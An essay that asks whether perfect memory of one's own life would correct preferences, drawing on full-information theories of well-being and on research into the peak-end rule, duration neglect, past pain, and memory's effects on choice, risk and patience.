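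Gerald Beaulieu answered in a master's thesis that enough memory would allow an advisor to appreciate conflicting points of view. This seems right about appreciation, since people can remember how a quarrel looked to them when they were angry and how it looked a week later. But to prefer one view to the other, a person has to judge them from some point of view, and a good memory does not supply a neutral one.

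Beaulieu (1997) answers a related complaint more successfully. Rosati argued that full-information theories cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, and her ideals may conflict with those. Beaulieu replies that ideals are motives too. If an irritable woman wishes she were patient, her advisor can consider that wish as well as her irritability.

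Loeb (1995) begins *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* by granting that better information often improves desires. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard will want it less after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. But it might take many lifetimes to learn everything relevant, and the advisor's verdict might keep changing as the advisor learned more. A theory could require only the information available from the science of the person's day, but Loeb thought this would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived.

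### One remembered life

Remembering one's own life demands much less than remembering a million lives. Nora has already lived everything she would recall, in order and without interference from other lives, so she needs no amnesia between one part and the next. Fifty years of memories might still distress her, but that danger is far closer to ordinary experience than the madness of Sobel's advisor.

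She is also unlikely to conclude that a forgetful person is better off dead, because she would remember decades of being forgetful and know they were mostly bearable. Contrast could still affect her on a smaller scale. If she recalls how happy she was on certain mornings in the chapel, her job may look dull to her in a way it never did before.

Disagreement between different ages is also easier to handle. Asking what Nora would prefer now already specifies which Nora we mean. We also have a reason to favor her at 50 over her at 20, since with perfect recall the older Nora would remember everything the younger one would, plus another thirty years. We couldn't choose between Sobel's advisors this way, because they would all remember the same lives. Nora's extra memories are not a decisive reason, though, because those thirty years also gave her new values. At 20 she might have said that nobody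 should consult a Nora who had lost her faith.

Unlike Rosati's advisor, who has no standpoint, Nora has a secular one and would judge her whole past from it. Suppose she remembers kneeling in the cold at six in the morning, certain that someone was listening. The memory may bring back the warmth she felt, and she may remember being certain, but she will not become certain again. Since much of her joy depended on that belief, she may now recall that joy the way people recall their delight at a letter that turned out to be forged.

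Sobel objects that recalling a life differs from living it. This objection therefore applies to a single life almost as strongly as to many, if the person's outlook has changed. It matters much less if their outlook has stayed the same. Ruth changed little over her three summers at the lake, so she can judge the first from the standpoint of the last without much distortion.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why changes like Nora's are so hard to judge. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of a durian. Some also change what people care about. Having a first child can do both, and Paul argues that prospective parents cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much they would value it. They do not know what having a child will be like, and they may value different things by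 the time they find out.

Perfect recall would remove the ignorance, at least for experiences the person has already had. Nora knows what it is like to have faith and to lose it, and at 20 she knew only the first. But even with perfect recall, she would not know which set of values to judge by. Her memory of the year she had before would also be less useful than it seems, because the community is now offering her a year among believers at the age of 50, either without faith or with faith regained, and she has lived through neither.

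Loeb's worry about time disappears, since Nora has already done all the learning, but his other worry gets worse. If a person's good were whatever they would prefer under perfect recall, two people with the same temperament and options might be better off in different places, one by the sea and the other in the mountains, only because the first had once spent a summer on the coast. That is a strong reason against defining a person's good by perfect recall, but not against using recall to correct preferences. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much information as the person can have, and perfect recall comes nearer to that than Railton's theory does.

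Carlsmith's worry remains too, although the advisor would be much less alien. Nora might first recall the mornings in the chapel or the disappointments that drove her out, and whichever came first could affect how she took the other. Sobel also objects, in a passage Murphy quotes, that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", and forgetting may be one of those limitations. Nora may be able to care about her present work partly because her memory of the chapel has faded.

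### Advice that the forgetful person could accept

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets aside whether an ideal advisor is possible and asks what the advisor could reasonably want for the actual person. If John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's aims but nothing about the neighbor's good. The advisor's wishes for the person might likewise reflect only the advisor's aims. It would also be unreasonable for the advisor to want the person's desires to appear or vanish without explanation. A woman about to drink bitter lemonade that she believes is gin would be alarmed if her desire for it suddenly vanished.

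Shemmer concludes that the advisor should want the person to have only those desires that it would be rational for the person to adopt on learning of the advisor's wish. The advisor must therefore be able to justify the desires, if not to the person, then to someone the person has good reason to trust. If the glass contained petrol, the advisor could do this by producing evidence. But suppose the advisor has had a religious conversion that the evidence allowed but did not require. He may think the person ought to convert too, but he can't say anything that would make it reasonable for the person to do so.

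The condition also excludes some ordinary advice. A man in the mood for an action film goes to a perfectly good one and has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama, and his advisor knows it. But nothing the man could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his mind, so on this version of the theory the advisor could not reasonably want him to see the drama. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him. Shemmer thinks no other version of Railton's theory is coherent, and that we must therefore give up either the theory or some of our ordinary ideas about well-being.

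Suppose Nora wants to be calmer but has forgotten that the silence in the community calmed her, even in weeks when she doubted. A Nora who remembered could tell the actual Nora how to achieve an aim she already has, and an old diary or a friend who was there might confirm that the silence helped. But if the case for going back rests only on a joy that the actual Nora no longer wants, the advice appeals to no aim she has, and the remembering Nora cannot justify it.

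Shemmer would be strict even if Nora did want to feel that joy again. He argues that nobody could verify, even in principle, that a delight the advisor reports is of a kind the person has felt before. His argument has some force when the advisor has had experiences that the person never had, but much less when the delight was the person's own, because she could check by remembering it.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also asks whether the advisor's wishes can matter to the actual person. David feels miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, although there is only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang considers whether outsiders can tell if David's advisor would want him to go. If they can't, Zhuang argues, then David's good rests on his own unexplained desires and the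 theory is circular. If they can tell because David is already a fan of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If they can tell only because David would become a fan once fully informed, that gives the actual David no reason to go, since he may feel nothing for music.

The charge of circularity looks weak, because there could be a fact about what David's advisor would want even if no outsider could discover it. Zhuang considers and rejects this reply. The point about the David who feels nothing for music is stronger, but it depends on his having no history with music. Suppose he loved it at 17 and has forgotten how much. His love of music would then come from his own life, and if remembering the concerts brought it back, he would have a reason to go that he could recognize as his. If he remembered every concert and still felt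 nothing, he would have no more reason to go than before.

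## Painful and pleasant episodes that are remembered differently from how they felt

David's memories of the concerts would help him decide about the festival only if they matched how much he enjoyed the concerts at the time. Ordinary memories of pleasure and pain often don't match, and in some experiments people have chosen to repeat the more painful of two experiences because they remembered it as the milder one. Whether remembering everything would have changed their choice depends on what they would have done with the memories.

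### Two ways to score an episode

Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode felt, moment by moment, while it lasted. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish both from the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which is what economists usually mean by utility. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful electric shock every time he uses it. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him. With perfect recall, he would prefer the other toaster after the first shock.

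Most cases are harder because the person remembers the episode but misjudges how it felt. Suppose Ruth has two dental treatments and rates her pain from 0 to 10 every minute.

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each minute | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 2, 5, 8, 7, 5, 3 |
| Sum | 22 | 30 |
| Average of worst and last minutes | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Average of all minutes | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The sum measures the experienced utility of the whole treatment, and by that measure the second treatment was worse. According to the peak-end rule, however, people later judge an episode roughly by the average of its worst and last minutes. If Ruth does so, she will remember the first treatment as worse. A related finding, called duration neglect, is that the length of an episode hardly affects how people judge it afterwards.

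Adding up Ruth's scores assumes that one minute at 8 is as bad as two minutes at 4, which she might deny. Kahneman and colleagues therefore start from three weaker assumptions: a neutral stretch of time makes an episode no better or worse, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part always improves the whole. They prove that, under these assumptions, the worth of an episode is ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is how the person feels at time t and v converts that feeling into a value. The function v never decreases and is zero for a neutral feeling, but the assumptions don't otherwise determine its shape.

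We can compare Ruth's treatments without knowing the shape of v, because the second contains all of the first, followed by two more painful minutes. According to Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), additional misery makes an episode worse. They call this temporal monotonicity and think it "has the force of a logical principle."

### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would violate the principle in a real choice. Thirty-two male students at the University of California held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the experimenter, without telling them, warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most found the warmer water less painful but still distinctly unpleasant. Half the students did the longer trial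 first. They all expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. Relief at the end seems to explain this, because 17 of the 21 students whose pain fell by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 14 chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. In a second experiment, where students did not rate their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the longer one.

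Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the extra pain a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage that would have made it worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water.

Perfect recall would have corrected some of what the students believed. On average, they said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest, although both trials began at the same temperature. Only 17 of the 32 correctly identified the longer trial, while nine noticed no difference in length and six thought it was the shorter one. But the students' choices correlated only weakly with their beliefs about length (0.16) and much more strongly with their judgments of overall discomfort (0.80). One student compared the durations after choosing and muttered that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense".

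In a related experiment, people had very little time to forget. They heard an unpleasant sound for ten seconds at 78 decibels and, immediately before or after, the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. When asked which they would rather hear again, they tended to choose the longer version, and this pattern did not change over ten decisions.

In 2003, Wirtz and colleagues studied students on spring break and found that the enjoyment students remembered predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, but the enjoyment they reported during it did not.

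### Colonoscopy

In a study that Redelmeier and Kahneman published in 1996, patients at a Toronto hospital rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and judged the total pain afterwards. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, but their length varied widely. Patients' judgments of total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and final pain, and of only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

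The doctors' opinions about whether a patient should have had more anesthetic were likewise almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted. Pain's effect on memory can't easily explain this, since the doctors hadn't felt the pain.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which version they were having. Those who had the modified version reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9). Asked to rank the colonoscopy among other unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist, 8.3% of the modified group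 ranked it as the worst, compared with 14.0% of the others.

It is less clear whether the modified procedure made patients more likely to return. Over the next five years or so, 53% of the modified group and 48% of the others had another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. The modified procedures also lasted less than a minute longer on average. The trial is therefore good evidence that a gentler ending improves how patients remember a procedure, but weak evidence that they will choose more pain over less.

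One result of the trial fits the peak-end rule rather poorly. Patients' average pain over the whole procedure predicted their later ratings better than either their worst or their final pain did alone. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from earlier research in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*. Peak and end together had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later judgments, but the average of the whole experience predicted those judgments about as well. Duration had essentially no effect. Tully and Meyvis had already argued in 2016 that people do not inherently give endings too much weight.

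Perfect recall would correct misjudgments that come only from remembering a few fragments of an episode, but people who judge an episode by the average of its moments would still ignore how long it lasted. Ruth's pain averaged 5.5 in the first treatment and 5.0 in the second, so she could remember every minute, average them correctly, and still prefer the second treatment, which hurt for longer.

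### Whether a complete record would reverse the choice

In a 1992 study described by Kahneman and colleagues, Varey and Kahneman showed people a series of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. The participants could see the complete record, so they didn't have to remember anything. The worst and final ratings still accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments of how unpleasant the episodes were, and adding duration explained only another 3%. They judged an episode with the ratings 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than one with the ratings 2, 5, 8, although the first was the second plus five more minutes of discomfort.

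Fredrickson and Kahneman showed participants short films, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some horrible, such as an amputation. Each film came in a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. Some participants later ranked the films from memory, while others knew about the ranking in advance and judged the films as they watched. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that a film's length had only a small effect on judgments in general, and an even smaller one on judgments from memory. Forgetting seems to make duration neglect somewhat worse, but people also neglect duration when they judge an experience as it happens.

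Presenting the record differently does seem to help. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people chose between written profiles of a short trial and a long one. People almost always chose the trial with less pain when they compared the two directly, but most implicitly preferred the longer one when they judged a series of profiles one at a time. The choices were hypothetical and the paper gives few details, but the result makes sense because a direct comparison shows clearly that the longer trial contains the shorter one.

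If Ruth can recall events on demand, she might therefore reach either conclusion. She might relive each treatment in turn, decide that the first was horrible and the second bearable, and book the second. Or she might compare them minute by minute, notice that they were identical for four minutes and that only the second continued, and book the first. Velleman objected to Brandt that accurate representations of the same facts can affect a person differently, as they do in Ruth's case. But Ruth has a reason to trust the minute-by-minute comparison more. People agree that duration matters when someone draws their attention to it, so the comparison shows her something she already considers relevant.

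I would be wrong to generalize from such an easy case, however, as would Ruth.

 

In most pairs of episodes, neither contains the other. Suppose a third treatment would take twelve minutes, with pain at a steady 3. Its ratings add up to 36, against 22 for the first treatment, yet Ruth might sensibly prefer it. She may think that a minute at 3 hardly matters and should count as 1, while the worse minutes of the first treatment count in full. The third treatment then scores 12 and the first at least 20. Alternatively, she may prefer it because she is ignoring its length. Perfect recall would give her all the ratings, but she would still have to decide how much a long, mild pain matters to her.

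### Good endings and good memories

Some people might deliberately choose a better ending. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a period of milder pain to a procedure only so that the patient will remember it more favorably. They expect that few patients would agree to this in advance, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. They don't think there is a simple answer to which preference should take priority.

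Perfect recall would weaken the case for prolonging a painful procedure to give it a gentler ending. This is supposed to help by leaving patients with a better impression of the procedure than their experience justified. A patient who remembered everything would also remember the extra minutes of pain when she compared the two versions. She might still choose the longer one because she found it comforting to relive a calm ending, but she would know that it involved more pain.

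The theory of experienced utility can include the pleasure of remembering. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the example of an extended outcome that combines a safari in Kenya with the later evenings of slides and stories. Someone who puts up with an uncomfortable trip for the sake of those evenings isn't necessarily making a mistake.

The theory has more difficulty with the order of events. Its three conditions imply that rearranging the moments of an episode doesn't change its worth, provided each moment feels the same. Suppose Ruth and her son barely speak for the first six days of a holiday and make up on the seventh. She might think this a much better holiday than one with a good first day and six days of silence, even if the moments added up to the same total. Part of the difference would be her relief on the last day, which the theory already counts as part of how that day felt. But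 she may also care that they made up, apart from how it felt. The theory allows for this, since it applies only where someone has already judged that experienced utility is a relevant standard. That judgment is plausible for a hand in cold water and much less so for a family holiday. Ruth could remember all six silent days perfectly and still prefer the holiday that ended well.

Holly Elmore (2017), in *The remembering self needs to get real about the experiencing self*, warns against deferring to people who look back. She argues that they too judge from a particular moment and have temptations, such as wanting to feel accomplished without doing the work. Someone who wishes on their deathbed that they had been more ambitious would enjoy the pride now, while an earlier self would have borne the effort. Perfect recall would partly address this problem, because the person would remember how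 tiring the effort was, but it would not make them impartial. Elmore would settle such conflicts by choosing the course that brings the most happiness across all moments, including those spent remembering. This rule would be fair if only happiness mattered, but Ruth can reject it if she values the reconciliation for its own sake.

### Pain that is over

People may also care less about pain simply because it is in the past. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) retells a famous example from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). You wake up in a hospital where surgeons operate without anesthetic and then give patients a drug that makes them forget the operation. A nurse can't remember whether you had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Parfit thought people would hope they had already had the ten-hour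 operation, even though their lives would then contain far more pain.

Parfit included the drug because painful memories are themselves unpleasant, and he wanted to isolate the effect of time. Later experiments suggest that forgetting makes a large difference to people's preferences. In a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, most adults preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future when they would never remember the past ones. When their memories were about to return, they showed no clear preference. Perfect recall would put everyone in the second situation, so it might make people much less willing to accept a large past pain to avoid a small future one.

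Shardlow and colleagues compared pain with the memory of pain more directly. They asked 325 adults to imagine having a disease with two forms, whose treatments were equally safe and effective. One form required an hour of intensely painful treatment that the patient would remember after a night's sleep, and the other required ten hours that the patient would permanently forget. Only 19 of 163 people preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come, compared with 55 of 162 when it was already over. Different people answered each version, and the disease was imaginary, so the study doesn't show that anyone would change their mind after treatment. But it suggests that people facing pain think mostly about getting through it, and that the memory matters more to them once the pain has passed.

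In a second experiment, 89 adults considered only past treatment and could say that they had no preference. Forty-two hoped their treatment had been the one remembered hour, 29 hoped it had been the ten forgotten hours, and 18 were indifferent. The researchers then made each person's preferred treatment longer to see when they would switch. About a quarter of those who preferred the forgotten pain would not switch even at 100 hours. These holdouts were about 8% of the whole sample, so the experiment provides little evidence that most people give past pain no weight at all.

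About a quarter of those who preferred the remembered hour refused to switch even when the choice was between ten hours they would remember and ten they would forget. They apparently wanted the memory itself, even though it was painful. Shardlow and colleagues suggest that such people may distrust whoever controls the forgetting, or may want to be able to explain to others what happened to them. Six of the 42 said their main reason was that they didn't want to forget parts of their lives, even bad ones.

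Of the 29 people who preferred the forgotten hours, ten said that pain they couldn't remember had in some sense not happened to them. Another twelve said it was less unpleasant to have had ten hours of pain they couldn't remember than one hour they could. With perfect recall, none of them could have the option they chose, because they would remember all ten hours, and presumably they would all prefer to have had one. Their present answers would then reflect a preference against perfect recall itself rather than a mistake about the treatments, since they would rather have suffered for nine more hours than remember the pain.

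## Choices that depend on which memories come to mind

A patient looking back on a colonoscopy has one episode to judge, but someone choosing a restaurant or a job may have hundreds of relevant experiences and will think of only a few before deciding. Many psychologists believe that people often have no settled preference in such cases. On this view, people construct a preference from whatever they can recall when they need one, and might construct a different one tomorrow.

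If a person's preference depends on which memories come to mind, she has no single present preference for perfect recall to correct. Suppose Ruth prefers the lake on days when she thinks of the bright evenings, and the city on days when she thinks of the rain. If perfect recall would make her prefer the city, it would change her preference only on the days when she thinks of the bright evenings.

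Remembering some things makes it temporarily harder to remember others, which psychologists call output interference. Someone listing favorite films may name four thrillers and find that only thrillers come to mind, although they also love a certain comedy. Similarly, a person who starts by recalling reasons for an option may then have trouble recalling some of the reasons against it.

### Reasons for keeping a mug

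Johnson, Häubl and Keinan tested this idea in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), starting from a well-known puzzle. Researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask how much money they would want for it. They ask others how much money they would take instead of a mug. Both groups are choosing between a mug and money, but the owners typically want at least twice as much money. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it.

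Johnson and colleagues proposed an explanation based on memory. Owners first ask themselves why they should keep the mug, then why they might want the money. Non-owners are more likely to start with the money. Recalling answers to the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second, so each group answers its first question more fully.

To test this, the researchers recorded people's thoughts as they decided and scored the order of those thoughts. The score is 1 if every thought in the mug's favor came before every thought against it, and −1 if the reverse. Suppose someone has five thoughts, and the first, second and fourth favor the mug. The median position is 2 for the favorable thoughts and 4 for the unfavorable ones. Doubling the difference and dividing by the number of thoughts gives a score of 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Owners scored 0.62 and people without a mug scored 0.26, so both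 groups tended to think of the mug's merits first, but owners did so more consistently.

The researchers then told people which reasons to list first. When each group had to use the order that came naturally to the other, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who did not own a mug. This is better evidence than the scores because the researchers controlled the order. But people told to begin with the mug's merits may also take the instruction as a hint that the merits matter most, which could raise their price without any interference in memory.

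*The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) supports a rival explanation, in which buyers and sellers both want a good deal by the standards of the market. In a meta-analysis and three experiments, owning an item did not change people's views of its quality or its appropriate market price. If owners mainly remembered good things about their mugs, we might expect them to rate the mugs more highly. The result doesn't refute Johnson and colleagues, though, because many reasons for keeping a mug have nothing to do with its quality, and an owner may remember one of those, such as having broken her last mug.

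The two explanations predict different effects of perfect recall. If the gap comes from blocked reasons, a person who could retrieve every reason would have the same list whether or not she owned the mug, so her two prices should move closer together. If it comes from wanting a good deal, she isn't missing any memories, so the gap should remain.

### Memories that stand out

The first memory that comes to mind is often an unusual one. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005), in *The least likely of times*, studied how this affects people's forecasts of their own feelings. Jarrett (2005), in *Overestimating the impact of future events*, describes how the researchers asked some commuters at a railway station to recall their worst experience of missing a train, some to recall any such experience, and others to recall a mixture. Commuters who could choose any experience described ones just as unpleasant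 as the first group's worst. Sports fans likewise recalled equally wonderful victories whether the researchers asked for the best one or for any.

The researchers also asked people how they would feel if they missed a train that day, or if their team won. Those who had recalled whichever experience came to mind made extreme forecasts. Those who had deliberately recalled their worst or best experience had equally extreme memories in mind, but only they knew that their memories were extreme, and they made more moderate forecasts.

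A commuter may therefore need to know how a memory compares with the rest more than he needs another vivid one. Suppose he has missed 30 trains. One made him miss a job interview, and the others each delayed him ten minutes. With perfect recall he could review all 30 and see that the interview was an exception. But if he can only recall events on demand, the interview may still come to mind first, and he may not go on to recall the others. PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* recommends deliberately recalling more than one event, so that they average out. The commuter can do this with an ordinary memory, unless the other delays were so dull that he has forgotten them.

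The same thing may happen when people think about one another. Morewedge (2012) proposed that people easily recall someone's atypical behavior and so give it too much weight when predicting what that person will do. Ruth might expect another quarrel with her son because she remembers the worst one, much as she would judge a dental treatment partly by its worst minute under the peak-end rule.

Extreme outcomes also affect gambling. In one experiment, people chose between a certain 20 points and an even chance of 40 points or nothing, which is worth the same on average. They took the gamble less often when the session also included larger prizes, which made winning nothing the worst possible result, than when it also included losses, which made winning 40 the best. The researchers believe that people remember the best and worst outcomes in a session more easily and so give them too much weight.

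In *Priming memories of past wins induces risk seeking*, Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2014) tested whether a reminder would have a similar effect. People repeatedly chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid a larger or a smaller reward with equal probability. Before some choices, they saw a cue that had previously accompanied one of the outcomes. Cues for the larger reward made people take more risks, while cues for the smaller reward had little effect.

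Reviews of research on priming, in which a cue influences later behavior, have found signs of publication bias and exaggerated effects in small studies. Ludvig and colleagues' result is therefore less secure than it looks, although a cue that people have learned to connect with a particular win is a fairly direct reminder of it.

The lasting effects of early luck seem weaker. In two experiments in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, people who often won on a risky option at the start did not keep choosing it more once the researchers made the odds equal. In every group, though, an extreme outcome most often came to mind first, and almost every group thought the more extreme outcome had been more likely. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* reports some lasting caution after early bad outcomes, but this faded as people gained new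 experience.

If people take more risks because they overestimate how often they won, perfect recall could correct the estimate. Someone who remembered 50 wins and 50 losses would know that the odds were about even, and she would learn nothing new from a reminder of one win. The reminder might still make winning feel more attractive even though she knew the odds, just as a person can know that a dog is harmless and still be afraid of it.

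### Happy memories and patience

Memories can also affect choices they contain no information about. Economists measure patience by how much less a reward is worth to a person when it is delayed. A common formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the reward's present value, A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k is the person's discount rate, which is lower for more patient people. Someone who is indifferent between $10 today and $20 in 30 days has a discount rate of 1/30, or about 0.033.

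Lempert and her colleagues found that young adults became more patient after recalling happy events. According to *A fragile effect*, people recalled several happy memories and, three days later, returned to the best ones before making choices about money. They discounted delayed rewards less than they did after relaxing, by 0.4 standard deviations in the first study and 0.29 in a follow-up. Ciaramelli and colleagues found lower discount rates in people who recalled vivid memories than in people who attended to their present experience.

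The effect did not appear in a study of older adults. Lempert, MacNear and colleagues (2020), in *Links between autobiographical memory richness and temporal discounting in older adults*, asked people aged 65 to 90 to describe twelve happy events. About a week later, the participants chose between $10 today and a larger sum, up to $35, after a delay of up to 180 days. They spent 20 seconds recalling one of the events before each set of six choices, and made the same choices after 20 seconds of relaxing. Recalling happy events made no detectable difference to the choices of the 34 people in the analysis.

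The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.48 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed one as small as 0.29. Recalling a happy event also hardly improved mood. People rated their feelings at 3.61 out of 4 afterward, compared with 3.53 after relaxing. Age may explain the different result, but the study had no young participants, and Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the original effect may be smaller than they first reported.

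Lempert and colleagues did find that people with richer memories were more patient. People tended to have lower discount rates if they described their memories with more details of time, place and sensation, such as "painted white railings", relative to details about what happened and how they felt (a correlation of −0.48). The researchers suggest that these people may also imagine the future more concretely, which makes a delayed reward seem closer.

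However, a correlation among 34 people doesn't show that restoring someone's memories would make them patient. Recalling the memories richest in such details did not make people more patient in the choices that followed. There was weak evidence of an effect when more of a memory's details, of any kind, belonged to the event itself. Imagining the future seems to influence patience more reliably. Of the three replications in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, only the one in which people imagined future events succeeded.

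Even if perfect recall made people more patient, it is unclear whether their new preference would deserve more weight. A woman who remembers her wedding learns nothing about what $20 will be worth to her next month. Sobel holds that corrected desires get their authority from accuracy. On that view, the memory would matter only if she had been picturing next month too dimly and now pictured it as it will be. If the memory just puts her in a generous mood, her patience reflects that mood rather than a more accurate picture of next month.

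### Two cafés

People also have to combine the memories they retrieve. Suppose Ruth has eaten five times at each of two cafés and rated every meal out of 10. Café A got 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, in that order, and café B got 5, 5, 5, 5 and 7.

Ruth could keep a running estimate for each café and forget the individual meals. Each estimate starts at her first rating and moves halfway toward each new one. Her estimate for A stays at 8 until the last meal, which brings it down to (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5. Her estimate for B rises from 5 to 6. If she remembered every rating and took the ordinary average, she would get a different result.

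| | Café A | Café B | Ruth prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running estimate | 5.5 | 6.0 | B |
| Average of all five meals | 7.0 | 5.4 | A |

Complete recall therefore reverses her preference. The running estimate gives the last meal half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, while the ordinary average gives each meal a fifth.

Ruth might instead think of just one meal at each café. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) found evidence that people often choose in roughly this way. They reanalyzed the choices of 20 people who had played four virtual slot machines with changing payouts, and compared two models. In the first, players kept a running average for each machine. In the second, they recalled a single past result from each, and were more likely to recall a recent one. The second model fitted every player's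 choices better.

In a second experiment, 21 people chose between two machines, each of which could win or lose them $5. Every play produced a ticket with a unique picture of an everyday object. Occasionally the researchers showed a picture and asked whether the player recognized it, which was meant to remind them of a particular play, on average 39 turns earlier. A result that old would barely affect a running average, and the picture gave no new information about the machines. Yet the result of the old play influenced the next choice about as much as a result from two or three turns ago.

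The experiment gave people a strong reason to memorize individual plays, so it may exaggerate how much they normally rely on such memories. The first experiment didn't encourage memorization, but it only compared how well two models fitted the data. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people sometimes choose by recalling single events. Duncan (2016) found that memories of past events influenced people's choices more after they had seen a familiar scene, and confirmed this in a second experiment. How much the past influences a choice may therefore depend on whether someone has just seen a familiar picture, even one irrelevant to the choice.

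If Ruth recalls one meal from each café, and her recall favors recent meals as much as her running estimate does, she has an even chance of recalling the 3 at A. In that case she chooses B, because both of her ratings for B are higher. Otherwise she recalls an 8 and chooses A. She would therefore choose each café half the time, although her running estimate always favors B. If she were equally likely to recall any of the meals, she would choose A four times in five.

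Perfect recall would not necessarily make her choice more stable. If she can recall any meal but still decides after recalling just one, she will keep changing her mind. To make a stable choice, she has to consider all the meals, or at least know how typical each one was.

### How forgetting can help

The average of all the meals is also not always the better guide. Suppose A replaced its cook just before Ruth's last visit. The four 8s were for the old cook's meals, and the 3 is her only evidence about the food she would get now. The running estimate of 5.5 is still too high because it includes the old cook's meals, but it is closer to the truth than the average of 7.0, and using it she would choose B. If she used the ordinary average and every later meal at A was also a 3, she would have to eat there four more times before A's average fell below B's.

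In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued that forgetting is generally well suited to a changing world. They studied newspaper headlines, speech to children and the senders of emails to see how the chance of a word or name coming up again depended on when it had last appeared. The chance fell quickly at first and then more slowly as time passed, and it was higher for words and names that had appeared often. Human memory fades in much the same way. They concluded that memory makes information available roughly in proportion to how likely a person is to need it.

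However, a memory that is rarely needed can still matter a great deal. If Ruth once became seriously ill after eating mussels at A, she may have no use for that memory for twenty years and then need it badly when mussels return to the menu. A rule that favors recent and frequent events would work well for most lunches, but it would tend to miss a single illness from long ago.

In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that the purpose of memory is to help people make good decisions, and that keeping as much information as possible does not always serve that purpose. Forgetting reduces the influence of outdated information, such as what the food was like under a previous cook. It also helps people generalize, because they lose details peculiar to one occasion.

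Statisticians call the second problem overfitting: following the accidents of one set of data so closely that predictions about new cases get worse. Suppose Ruth remembers that her one good meal at B was on a rainy Tuesday, at the table by the window. With only five meals, she can easily find a rule that fits them all, such as that B is good on rainy Tuesdays. If she had forgotten the weather and the table, she would expect a mediocre meal with an occasional better one, and would probably be right.

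Someone with perfect recall could still give old evidence less weight. Ruth could calculate the running estimate from her complete record, but nobody could recover the record from the estimate, because a figure of 5.5 could come from four excellent meals and a bad one or from five mediocre ones. If the old cook came back and Ruth remembered the 8s, she could expect another 8 at once. With only the running estimate, she would expect a 5.5, and after one more excellent meal a 6.75. Statisticians similarly avoid overfitting without deleting their data, for instance by preferring simple rules to complicated ones.

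With perfect recall, she might also know when the old evidence stopped being relevant. If a waiter had mentioned the new cook and she had forgotten, she would now remember the remark and could disregard the first four meals. If nobody had told her, she could notice that a 3 after four 8s was odd and wonder what had changed, but she might reasonably conclude that the kitchen had just had a bad day.

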